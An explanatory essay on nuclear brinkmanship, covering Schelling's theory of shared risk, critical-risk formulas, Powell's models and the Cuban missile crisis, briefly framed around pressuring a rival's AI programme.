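# Nuclear brinkmanship against a rival's AI programme: coercion by shared risk

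## How the risk of an unintended nuclear war can coerce

Brinkmanship means coercing an opponent by deliberately raising a risk of disaster that both sides share. Between nuclear powers, the disaster is a war that neither government would choose and neither fully controls. The word dates from the 1950s, when John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told *Life* magazine about going "to the brink" of war, and the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson turned the phrase against him. According to Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, Dulles presented the method as a kind of deterrence, and the opponent he described had no nuclear weapons.

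A nuclear-armed opponent is harder to coerce than one without nuclear weapons, and how to do it occupied American strategists for much of the Cold War. Most later work starts from the solution offered by the economist Thomas Schelling. He argued that a government that could never sensibly choose nuclear war can still create a risk of one and use that risk as pressure. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind in artificial intelligence, and feared what a rival would do with its lead, might try to stop the rival's programme in the same way. How well that could work depends first on how such pressure works between any two nuclear states.

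### Why a deliberate threat is hard to believe

A state has a second-strike capability when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Carrying out a threat of deliberate nuclear attack against such a state would be suicidal. Suppose a government announces that it will launch unless its rival leaves a disputed province, and the rival stays. The government must choose between losing the province and losing its own cities. The rival stayed because it expected the government to give up the province.

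Some threats are believed even when carrying them out would be against the threatener's interests. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), remarked that nobody imagined Churchill recalculating overnight whether Britain should fight on the beaches. People expect armies to defend their homelands, even hopelessly. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, however, was a matter of policy, and people need more reason to believe a threat of that kind. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a paper from RAND, the American defence research institute, lists four ways to make such a threat more believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up forfeits that he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or actually be irrational, as Hitler was).

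The game of chicken shows what binding oneself achieves. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to swerve loses. Each wants to win but would rather swerve than crash. Each should do the opposite of what he is certain the other will do, so the game has two stable outcomes, one for each winner, and its rules don't determine which will occur. A driver can settle the game in his favour by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, provided that the other driver sees him do it and has not just done the same. The nuclear counterpart would be a machine that launches by itself when the rival crosses a line. No leader would want one for stakes lower than national survival. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott note in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that the Russians came closest to building a system of automatic retaliation.

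### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a threatener must usually say that he *will* act. If he says only that he *may*, he admits that the decision is still his, and his opponent will guess that he would rather not act. The exception is when the outcome really does lie partly outside the threatener's control, which makes "may" credible. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, an idea he had worked out in a 1959 paper for RAND.

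Thomas Schelling's example is a rowing boat. If one passenger says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. The rocking must put the boat in real danger, because the other passenger could disbelieve a mere announcement of danger too. By the same reasoning, a government cannot just tell its enemy that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everybody less sure that events will stay under control.

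Schelling illustrated the pure form of the threat with an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel. The threatener shows the enemy that the wheel will spin once a day and that, if a certain number comes up, the box will set off total war. The box keeps running until the enemy complies, and nobody can stop it before then. A box certain to explode on the first day would be useless, because the enemy would have no time to comply and both sides would die for nothing. The odds on each spin have to be low enough to leave time for surrender and high enough to make delay unpleasant. Schelling suggested thinking of a 1 per cent weekly risk of enormous disaster as something like a steady weekly loss of 1 per cent of that disaster. At 1 per cent a week, the cumulative chance of war is about 5 per cent after five weeks, nearly 10 per cent after ten, and 41 per cent after a year.

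Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), economists who have modelled brinkmanship with numbers, give the general reason for keeping threats small. A threat may fail and have to be carried out, or the threatened event may happen by mistake, and a larger threat would then do more harm. If threats always succeeded and mistakes never happened, the size of a threat would not matter, because the threatener would never have to carry it out.

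Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope, uneven and steeper towards the chasm, rather than a cliff edge where a man can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. A climber on the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the man roped to him, and neither knows exactly how much risk one more step adds. Schelling carried the argument further in the chapter of *Arms and Influence* on the manipulation of risk, where he described crises as competitions in risk-taking. In the book, he cited fighter pilots who "buzz" another aircraft, flying dangerously close to it, as the purest real example he knew.

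An aggressor who gets away with one crisis should not expect better odds in the next, just as a man who survives one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette has no reason to think the game safe. A threat of this kind can also exist without anyone intending it. When both sides take sensible precautions in a crisis, the precautions themselves may make war more likely, and each side has to take that risk into account whether or not the other meant it as pressure.

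### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from starting something, while compellence, a word Schelling introduced in 1966, aims to make an opponent stop or undo something already under way. He illustrated the difference with a car in a road. If I park across your path, you must decide whether to collide, and I need do nothing more. If you want to make me move, you have to put yourself on course to hit me unless I do, but I can see that you can still brake.

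*Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes on strategy, traces the difference to timing, initiative and monitoring. A deterrent threat can stand for decades without a deadline. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because an opponent with unlimited time can keep promising to comply, and a way to check that he has complied. For compellence, the threatener must also move first. Schelling observed that compellence therefore tends to involve hurting the opponent *until* he complies, whereas deterrence involves threatening to hurt him *if* he transgresses.

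That is awkward when the harm is nuclear war, but a state can create and share a small, continuing risk of war without destroying itself at once. Schelling added in a footnote that a state that can call off the risk at any time has not yet won anything, because the opponent may stand firm and hope that the state which started the danger will lose its nerve first. The threatener gains a war of nerves on even terms, in place of a contest it would have lost by default had neither side acted. This qualification fully applies to a demand that a rival halt a research programme already running, because such a demand is compellent.

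### Where the risk comes from

Autonomous risk is the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war through accident, misreading or loss of control, without a deliberate decision to start one. In a crisis between two nuclear states, one may order a nuclear alert, which raises the readiness of its nuclear forces. Crews load weapons and cut the time they need to launch, so more people than usual are handling live weapons, and doing so in a hurry.

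Forces at known bases are easy targets, so commanders disperse them by sending submarines to sea and moving mobile launchers out of their garrisons. Dispersal makes a disarming first strike harder, which should ease tension, but it also lengthens the capital's lines of control over its weapons. A government that fears losing its capital may then let lower-ranking officers fire on their own authority. Pauly and McDermott contrast arrangements that delegate this authority with ones that keep it at the centre. Delegation, large and mobile forces, and a lack of safeguards such as permissive action links (locks that keep a warhead unusable until a code is entered) all raise the risk of an accident in a crisis.

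Early warning is another weak point. In quiet times, a duty officer who sees missiles on a radar screen will suspect the radar. In a crisis, leaders may fear missing a real attack more than reacting to a false one, and so accept more false alarms. The two sides' ships and aircraft also operate closer together than usual. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988. Both shootings happened at moments of heightened tension and killed civilians whom nobody had decided to attack.

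The other side sees each of these steps and responds with its own. Schelling tried to calculate how far such mutual fear could reinforce itself. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being struck by surprise −0.5, and a war in which both strike 0. He assumed that each side had some fixed probability of attacking even when it should not, through error or irrationality. If that probability is 20 per cent for both, restraint is worth 0.64 to each and attack 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack.

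In this model, fear changes nothing up to a threshold and makes war certain beyond it. If *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack, the threshold is a probability of 1 − *h*, or 50 per cent with these numbers. If an enemy could destroy a state's forces on the ground, *h* is higher for that enemy, and at *h* = 0.9 a 10 per cent suspicion would be enough to cause war. A state practising brinkmanship may therefore be unable to adjust the danger gradually.

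Schelling wanted the autonomous risk low most of the time. In his magazine essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. Explaining how such a risk coerces is consistent with wishing there were less of it, though a state that made its forces perfectly safe would also give up a means of pressure.

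A state that is weak in other respects has the strongest motive to keep the ability to coerce by raising the risk of nuclear war. Schelling argued that even a limited war that a country does not expect to win may deter, because it makes a much larger war more likely. He pictured a European country with a modest nuclear force that wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. If it threatened to devastate the Soviet Union, Moscow would ignore it. If it instead sent one nuclear-armed missile a day over Soviet territory, each with a random device that might set it off, it would have a way to press its demand. The country could not hope to beat the Soviet army, but it would only need to stand the danger longer than Moscow could.

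### Critical risk

That comparison can be quantified using critical risk, the highest probability of war that a state would accept rather than give way. Critical risk here measures resolve, a state's willingness to run risk over a given stake.

Take the state under pressure first, and call it the target. Set the value of halting its activity at 0, the value of continuing in peace at B, and the value of war at −D. If it holds out and the probability of war is *p*, it gets B with probability 1 − *p* and −D with probability *p*. Holding out is better than halting as long as

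(1 − *p*)B − *p*D > 0, which rearranges to *p* < B/(B + D).

The challenger, which wants the activity stopped, values success at 0, a lost contest at −L and war at −W. If it gives up it gets −L for certain. If it presses on and the target then yields, it loses nothing except in the event of war, so its expected value is −*p*W. It presses as long as

−*p*W > −L, which rearranges to *p* < L/W.

Now let B = 10, D = 990, L = 50 and W = 1000. The target's critical risk is 10/1000, or 1 per cent, and the challenger's is 50/1000, or 5 per cent. The challenger would accept a manoeuvre that creates a 3 per cent chance of war, but the target would not, so the target gives way. If L falls to 5, because losing the contest would hurt the challenger much less than it seemed, the challenger's critical risk drops to 0.5 per cent. The advantage then passes to the target, which will tolerate any risk that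 the challenger is willing to create.

These formulas do not include the size of the two economies or armies, or the quality of their technology, which matter only if they change what the states stand to gain or lose. It also does not matter whose unit of value is larger, since each critical risk is a ratio of one state's own losses. Military strength can affect the result through W, the loss from war. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued that a state with a superior arsenal will risk more at the brink, since it could destroy part of the enemy's force before launch. In the example, halving W to 500 doubles the challenger's critical risk to 10 per cent. Pauly and McDermott reply, using the climbers analogy, that a man who means to cut the rope and push his rival over may have a blunt knife, or his rival may see the knife and move first.

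President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, much higher than any of these percentages. With D at 990, a target would need a B of 495 to accept a one-in-three risk, so it would run that much risk only for stakes comparable in size to the disaster.

Each formula also makes the generous assumption that the other side is sure to yield if war does not come first. Suppose instead that the chance of this is only *q*, and that a state gives way itself if the other side keeps resisting. The challenger's limit becomes *q*L/(W − L + *q*L), and the target's becomes *q*B/(*q*B + D). At *q* = 0.5, the challenger's limit falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, and the target's from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the target is certain that the challenger is bluffing, while the challenger gives itself less than about one chance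 in five of success, the challenger's limit falls below the target's. These beliefs alone would then make the state with more at stake quit first.

### What Powell's models add

If both states knew all these values, there would hardly be a crisis. The target would see that its value was 1 per cent against the challenger's 5, and it would halt before anyone loaded a weapon. Robert Powell, who did most to turn Schelling's argument into formal models, treated a crisis as a contest between states that do not know each other's resolve. In his *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990), each state in turn can quit or take a further step that raises the autonomous risk. A step is rather like a bid, and the political scientist James Fearon has likened nuclear crises to auctions. By going further, a state gives the other some reason to think it resolute, since an irresolute state would probably have stopped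 by now. Both keep revising their estimates until one finds the risk too high or war happens.

In these models, the danger comes from states' uncertainty about each other's resolve. Two states that each think the other will probably back down can both keep escalating until the risk of war is high. The more resolute state may not win, because it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and back down too early.

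The early models made the balance of military power almost irrelevant, though leaders in some real crises had plainly weighed how much force to use against the danger it would bring. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) builds that trade-off into the model. A challenger that commits more force does better in the local fight but runs a greater risk of nuclear escalation. The main result is that the challenger commits less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute party, because using extra force against a defender who will probably fight on mostly adds danger.

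The sharpness of the trade-off depends on the forces involved. Powell treats a strategic balance as less stable when each increase in power adds more risk. He uses this to formalise the stability-instability paradox, the old suspicion that states which feel safe from nuclear war feel freer to fight smaller wars. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a later article in *International Organization*, models states that fight conventionally over an asset, knowing that the fight could accidentally escalate into a strategic nuclear exchange. *Threading the Needle* (2025) examines how a challenger can keep the trade-off manageable. One condition is that the challenger has a limited conventional option that can succeed without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect.

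These later models give weaker states less reason to expect brinkmanship to work. A challenger with a good limited option can put pressure on its rival through both local success and the risk that comes with it, while a challenger without such an option can use only risk, and its rival knows this.

### Whether leaders can lose control

The argument so far assumes that a war nobody decided on could happen. Many historians and political scientists doubt it. Geoffrey Blainey, in *The Causes of War* (1973), argued that no war is accidental, because governments choose to begin wars even though they misjudge how long and bloody those wars will be. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (CNAS, 2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg of MIT disputes the common fear that incidents like those of 2024 in the Middle East, Russia and the South China Sea might push policymakers into wars they do not intend. Daniel (2024), an MIT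 article on his work, quotes him as saying that incidents can escalate a crisis but that "truly inadvertent wars are rare". Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, argue that a military mishap might be a pretext for war but not its cause.

Powell had stated a related objection in the theory's own terms in 1985. If both sides have secure second-strike forces and are rational, each would rather stop at any stage than go on to annihilation, so a limited step stays limited. General war would require someone to act irrationally, and if that is implausible, a limited step creates no real risk of general war.

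Schelling replied that governments do not decide like single rational persons. Several people take part, with different values and different readings of the enemy, and the result may depend on who is in the room and which study happens to be finished. Subordinates may hold part of the authority and use it differently than the president would. Two governments may each commit themselves to a position, believing the other will back down. Even if every leader is sane and the radar works, there is a risk of war because nobody can forecast exactly what an exhausted cabinet will do several days into a crisis.

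Pauly and McDermott think Schelling conceded too much to chance. They argue that an accident cannot start a nuclear war by itself, because even after a stray weapon explodes, somebody has to decide to respond. They replace Schelling's slope with a series of ledges: a climber who slips lands on the next one down, perhaps hurt, and still has to choose whether to climb up or go lower. They agree with Blainey up to this point, but they deny that leaders will choose calmly. They trace the risk to three mechanisms: accidents, after which leaders still make the decision; failures of self-control, when leaders decide in panic or misread the enemy; and loss of control over others, such as an officer with delegated authority. They also emphasise the desire for revenge, overconfidence, and the pleasure people take in hurting those they blame. They recall that McKinley blamed the war of 1898 with Spain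 on inflamed public opinion and a Congress that nobody could hold in check, and that General Tojo, arguing for war in 1941, said that a man sometimes has to jump with his eyes closed from the veranda of Kiyomizu Temple.

Such examples show leaders choosing badly, which Blainey never denied. They come from wars that at least one side thought it might survive, and laboratory findings on anger and risk do not establish what a president would do when faced with a launch order. The sceptics' evidence is limited in the same way, since it comes almost entirely from wars in which fighting was not suicide.

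The sceptics also need to show more than that unintended war is rare, because a small risk can still be large enough to coerce. In the worked example, a 1 per cent chance of war was enough to change the target's decision. If twenty nuclear crises had each carried that chance, the probability of no war in any of them would still be 82 per cent, so a record without nuclear war is about what one would expect even if the danger had been real every time.

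A more serious difficulty for brinkmanship is psychological. The target has to feel the risk before it will make concessions to end it, but Pauly and McDermott cite evidence that leaders play down this sort of danger. People at the top of hierarchies overestimate their control over events, including their own side's accidents. They also see the opponent as more united and disciplined than it is, a bias that Robert Jervis described, so when an enemy pilot strays or an enemy battery fires without orders, they tend to take it for deliberate aggression. Acting mad does not solve the problem, because a target that believes the challenger really is out of control has no reason to expect the danger to end if it complies.

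## The Cuban missile crisis of 1962

In October 1962 the leaders of both superpowers feared an unintended war, a danger that leaders may often play down. That summer and autumn the Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose communist government had defeated an American-sponsored invasion the year before. American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed the launch sites. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. Historians now have records from inside both governments, so they can compare what each side did to frighten the other with what the other side actually feared.

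### The demands and the choice of a quarantine

The Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, met on 22 and 23 October, just before and just after Kennedy announced on television that the United States had found the missiles. *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), an official's notes held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records Khrushchev telling his colleagues that he had not wanted a war, only to "intimidate and restrain" the United States over Cuba. His position was weak because the Americans could invade an island so near Florida and the Soviet Union could not defend it with conventional forces. The missiles could not deter anyone while they were secret, and Khrushchev complained that the deployment was unfinished and that Moscow had not yet published its defence treaty with Cuba.

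Kennedy's demand was compellent, because some of the missiles were already on the island. Their military importance was doubtful, and Kennedy stood to lose mostly politically if they stayed. At the first meeting of his advisers, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued that the missiles hardly changed the strategic balance, since Soviet missiles could already reach the United States from Soviet territory. But Kennedy had warned publicly in September that he would not accept offensive weapons in Cuba, and Theodore Sorensen, his adviser and speechwriter, thought that doing nothing would have badly damaged him abroad.

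Kennedy's advisers met as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, and at first most of them wanted to bomb the sites. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*, military commanders could not guarantee that they would destroy every site before the Soviets fired some of the missiles. The CIA was not sure it had found all the sites, and it had not. The idea of a surprise attack also reminded the advisers uncomfortably of Pearl Harbor.

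Bombing the missile sites would have killed Soviet soldiers in the first hour and left Khrushchev to choose between humiliation and retaliation. Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. The risk was small at first, and Khrushchev then had to decide whether his ships would try to get through. The quarantine could keep out more missiles, but it could not remove those already in Cuba, where crews were hurrying to finish the sites. To get the missiles out, Kennedy had to make Khrushchev expect something worse than a quarantine.

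### How each step changed the risk

The quarantine took effect on 24 October. According to Barton Bernstein, a historian writing for the Arms Control Association, the American government was unsure that week what would happen if the Soviets challenged the line by force or did not soon agree to withdraw. Khrushchev had already made a clash at sea less likely. On 23 October, the Presidium ordered home the ships that were still far from Cuba, including those carrying the longer-range R-14 missiles. It let the *Aleksandrovsk* go on to the nearest Cuban port with 24 one-megaton warheads for the R-14s and 44 smaller ones for cruise missiles. It also told four submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo, to keep going. These two decisions left in place a danger that Kennedy did not know about.

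On the day the quarantine began, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, the last level of readiness before war. According to *As Seen by the US*, a later chronology of the crisis from JFK: The Last Speech, Khrushchev concluded from the alert and a stiff letter from Kennedy that the United States was preparing to fight both Cuba and the Soviet Union. The chronology also describes Soviet radar tracking nuclear-armed American bombers that flew towards the Soviet border and turned back. The Presidium notes do not mention the alert, so they give no direct evidence that it influenced Khrushchev, though they are too brief for the omission to settle much.

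The preparations for an invasion probably worried Khrushchev more. He had noticed an American exercise with 20,000 marines, code-named Ortsac ("Castro" backwards), and taken it for a rehearsal. By 27 October, American military chiefs were completing their plans for a full invasion.

The Americans did not know what an invading force would meet in Cuba, where the Soviet Union had nearly 100 tactical nuclear weapons for battlefield use. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet warheads reached the island on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there. At the Presidium meeting of 22 and 23 October, Khrushchev considered using tactical weapons against an airborne landing while holding back the strategic ones. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, advised waiting, to avoid giving the Americans grounds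 for using their own nuclear weapons.

Accounts differ on who could have fired these weapons. According to the Harvard Gazette (2007), participants learned at reunions after the Cold War that Soviet field commanders had authority to fire tactical missiles without asking Moscow. Some historians who have studied the Soviet records say that General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, never had that authority during the crisis. Even if they are right, American troops would have landed among Soviet units that had nuclear weapons and might have lost contact with Moscow. Kennedy's advisers knew less about the nuclear risk of an invasion than about that of any other step, although it was the step the United States was best equipped to take.

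### What the leaders did not order

On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without waiting for permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. ExComm had expected to answer such an attack by bombing the battery responsible, but Kennedy held off. Another U-2, collecting air samples near Alaska, strayed over Siberia on the same day. The Soviets did not shoot it down, but American fighters took off to protect it. Thomas Blanton writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that each fighter carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles. Khrushchev complained in his next letter to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the intruder for a bomber.

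The most alarming event began when American destroyers found the submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. B-59's batteries had run down, and it surfaced that night. The National Security Archive (2022) published in English the only public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard. He described searchlights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not tell what was happening.

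Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought the war had started. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

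This evidence has weaknesses. Ketov was not aboard, and the crew members who confirmed the order had not seen the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov, the one eyewitness who spoke publicly, avoided the subject of a nuclear launch, though he said that the captain might have dived by instinct and then believed he was at war. The commanders' draft report to Moscow in December 1962 left out the incident. But the witnesses agree that Savitsky was in shock and believed, at least briefly, that he was under attack, and he certainly had a nuclear torpedo. The American navy did not know he had one (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

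Both governments knew about the downed U-2, and the Americans used it the same evening to persuade the Soviets that time was short. But neither leader knew what had happened on B-59, so it could not have influenced them. The B-59 incident, one of the most dangerous of the crisis, therefore made war more likely without making either leader more willing to concede.

### Kennedy's estimate of the odds

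Sorensen's 1965 biography of Kennedy reports that the president later said the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him to be between one in three and even. The estimate is second hand, and Kennedy left no calculation to support it. The Harvard Gazette later attributed the range to historians judging in hindsight, and added an estimate of 100 million deaths.

Kennedy would have estimated the risk as higher if he had known about the tactical warheads in Cuba and the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59, and as lower if he had known that Khrushchev had begun to look for a way out by 25 October. American and Soviet veterans of the crisis met in Moscow in January 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that nobody there could put a number on an acceptable risk of nuclear war, and that they still disagreed about how great the risk had been.

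Most historians think the danger was severe. Andrew Cockburn's *Defensive, Not Aggressive* (2021) reviews two books that disagree about it. Serhii Plokhy, in *Nuclear Folly*, holds that the world escaped by luck, while Theodore Voorhees argues that much of the menace was posturing by Kennedy and Khrushchev, neither of whom intended to start a nuclear war. Voorhees may be right about their intentions, but those intentions did not stop the captain of B-59 from misreading a searchlight.

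Kennedy's figure is better evidence of how afraid he was than of the true odds. If he meant it, the risk he was running was far higher than his critical risk could plausibly have been, since McNamara thought the missiles made little military difference. This helps explain why he offered Khrushchev something in return for removing them.

### The settlement

On 26 October, Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy, vaguely offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he sent a public letter that also required the Americans to remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. An adviser who took part in the American discussions later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that in Washington's view the United States would be publicly sacrificing an ally's security with a gun to its own head.

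That evening, the president's brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Each man wrote a record of the conversation. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, Robert Kennedy (1962) presented himself as delivering a threat. By his account, he told Dobrynin that he needed a commitment by the next day to remove the bases, and that if the Soviets did not remove them, the Americans would. He wrote that he had refused any "quid pro quo" over Turkey. Someone then crossed out by hand a sentence saying he had told Dobrynin that the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in four or five months.

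Anatoly Dobrynin (1962), in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, described Kennedy as visibly upset and worried about losing control. Kennedy warned him that if American aircraft began to return fire, they would start a chain reaction that would be hard to stop, and that if the Americans bombed the sites, the Soviets would respond somewhere in Europe. He said that some of the generals were "itching for a fight" and that the situation "might get out of control". Kennedy also said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey, but needed four to five months and could say nothing publicly, because a unilateral announcement would tear NATO apart.

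Robert Kennedy's memorandum describes an ordinary threat that the United States will attack unless Moscow complies. Dobrynin's cable describes something very close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", since the president is warning of a war he does not want and may be unable to prevent. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Robert Kennedy was writing for a file that might one day embarrass his brother, and Dobrynin probably wanted to show Moscow that he had obtained something. The crossed-out sentence supports Dobrynin's account on Turkey, as do later events.

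Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October and then tried to get the American promise about the missiles in Turkey in writing. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that on 30 October Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding aloud but handed back Khrushchev's letter, saying that such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career. The United States removed the Jupiters the following spring. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of 1969 described the Turkish offer but, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* notes, denied that it was an explicit exchange. The president's other advisers did not admit to the trade for many years.

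### Why Khrushchev withdrew

Khrushchev raised his terms and then lowered them within four days. On 25 October, according to *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), he told the Presidium that he would dismantle the missiles and let United Nations inspectors verify it if Kennedy promised to leave Cuba alone. The notes of that meeting do not mention Turkey. On 27 October, according to *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he thought the Americans would probably not attack, though nobody could guarantee it, and he added the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan to his demands. Soon afterwards, he learned about the U-2 shot down over Cuba and received a letter from Fidel Castro, who expected an American attack within days. He accepted Kennedy's terms on 28 October.

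Khrushchev thus raised his demands when he thought war less likely and lowered them when he thought it more likely, which is how a target of brinkmanship should behave. Two days later he told the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný that "this time we really were on the verge of war" and that he could not be sure the Americans would hold back, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). Blanton likewise thinks the leaders drew back because they both sensed events were getting out of control.

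However, the war that Khrushchev feared would have begun with an American attack on Cuba, and he expected to lose that fight. He wrote to Castro in January 1963 that an invasion would have defeated both the Cubans and the Soviet forces fighting beside them. A Pentagon study written about two weeks after the crisis concluded that the Soviets withdrew because they would have faced a losing fight in Cuba. The National Security Archive points out that the study's writers knew nothing about the missile trade or the near-collisions between the two sides' forces. In 1982, McNamara, Sorensen and four other former officials also publicly credited the outcome to American conventional superiority in the area.

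Marc Trachtenberg's *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985) is the best-known scholarly case that American nuclear superiority also mattered politically in 1962, though he warned that this did little to settle wider questions of policy. By McNamara's later count, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300. McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, denied that superiority had settled the crisis. The political scientist Joseph Nye, writing in The Moscow Times (2012), argued that the ratio mattered less than the fear that even a few weapons would get through.

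American behaviour supports Nye. The United States had roughly seventeen times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet Kennedy declined to bomb the missile sites, partly because some missiles might be launched first, and he traded away the Jupiter missiles to end the crisis. The ratio may have frightened Khrushchev more than it reassured Kennedy, but the Presidium notes do not show Khrushchev weighing it.

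The secret deal over American missiles in Turkey may not have been what resolved the crisis, although The American Scholar's review of Plokhy's book says it ultimately was. On 25 October, Khrushchev was already ready to dismantle the missiles in Cuba without it. The notes for 28 October in *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) record the agreement to dismantle them during the main session, and Dobrynin's message about Robert Kennedy only in a later continuation. The order of items in such rough notes is weak evidence, but it suggests that Khrushchev had made up his mind before he heard the offer. According to the National Security Archive, he called the promise about Turkey "symbolic" in his memoirs because the missiles there were obsolete. He valued the promise not to invade Cuba more, and told Novotný that it had achieved his main aim.

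Shared risk and local military strength most likely ended the crisis together. American forces around Cuba made an attack believable, and the danger that an attack would lead to nuclear war made both leaders willing to settle quickly. Kennedy's offer to remove American missiles from Turkey made agreement easier, but it is probably better evidence of his fear than of Khrushchev's.

### Why the demand suited brinkmanship

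Kennedy was asking for one specific act, the removal of the missiles from Cuba. The missiles were either there or not, so the two sides never had to argue about how much compliance was enough. American aircraft could photograph the sites, and Kennedy could see from day to day whether work on them was continuing. Khrushchev could reverse the deployment by shipping the missiles home, and he could still threaten the United States from Soviet territory, where he told Novotný the missiles would be safer anyway. Their removal would also be visible, so Kennedy would know when to stop the pressure.

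Verification was difficult because Castro refused to let inspectors in. The Soviets instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft and warships could count them. This worked only for large objects. David Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* describes the CIA director warning Kennedy on 17 November that Cuba still held several kinds of short-range Soviet missile. The United States also never found the warheads, and it did not know that Moscow had promised to give the tactical ones to Castro. Khrushchev's envoy to Havana, Anastas Mikoyan, decided in November that the promise was a mistake, and the Soviet Union took those warheads home.

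The United States also had the stronger forces in the Caribbean. Kennedy could threaten to remove the missiles by force, and Khrushchev believed that he might. Because Khrushchev had no such option near Cuba, the obvious place for him to respond was Berlin, where the Soviet army had the local advantage, but he did not act there.

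## The nuclear alerts of October 1969 and October 1973

In the Cuban crisis, Strategic Air Command went on alert while the United States was also preparing an invasion, so it is hard to tell how much the alert itself impressed Khrushchev. The United States was not preparing an invasion during two later alerts, both under President Richard Nixon. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American forces around the world, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. In October 1973 his advisers ordered an alert within hours of a Soviet warning about the Middle East.

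The American armed forces grade their readiness on the DEFCON (defense condition) scale, which runs from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. According to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs*, the system dates from 1959, and the United States first used it in May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed. The 1973 alert moved forces to DEFCON 3. The 1969 operation did not change the DEFCON level, which made it easier to hide but also harder to understand.

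### The secret readiness test of 1969

Nixon believed that Moscow could deliver a settlement in Vietnam. In February 1969 he told President de Gaulle that the Soviets had great influence in North Vietnam and supplied 85 per cent of its weapons, according to documents in Burr and Kimball's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002). He also believed that nuclear threats worked. He had been Eisenhower's vice president, and Eisenhower was convinced that a nuclear warning to China had helped end the Korean War in 1953. When Eisenhower repeated this to Lyndon Johnson in 1965, State Department officials searched the files and found no record of such a specific warning. Burr and Kimball (2015), who tell this story in a later collection of documents, think other considerations mattered far more to Mao.

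In March 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, sent Nixon a paper arguing that "we must worry the Soviets about the possibility that we are losing our patience" and might get out of control. This resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. The navy then practised laying mines in the Philippines to make Hanoi fear for its main port, Haiphong, but Hanoi did not give way. In July Nixon warned Hanoi through a French intermediary that if there was no solution by 1 November, he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force".

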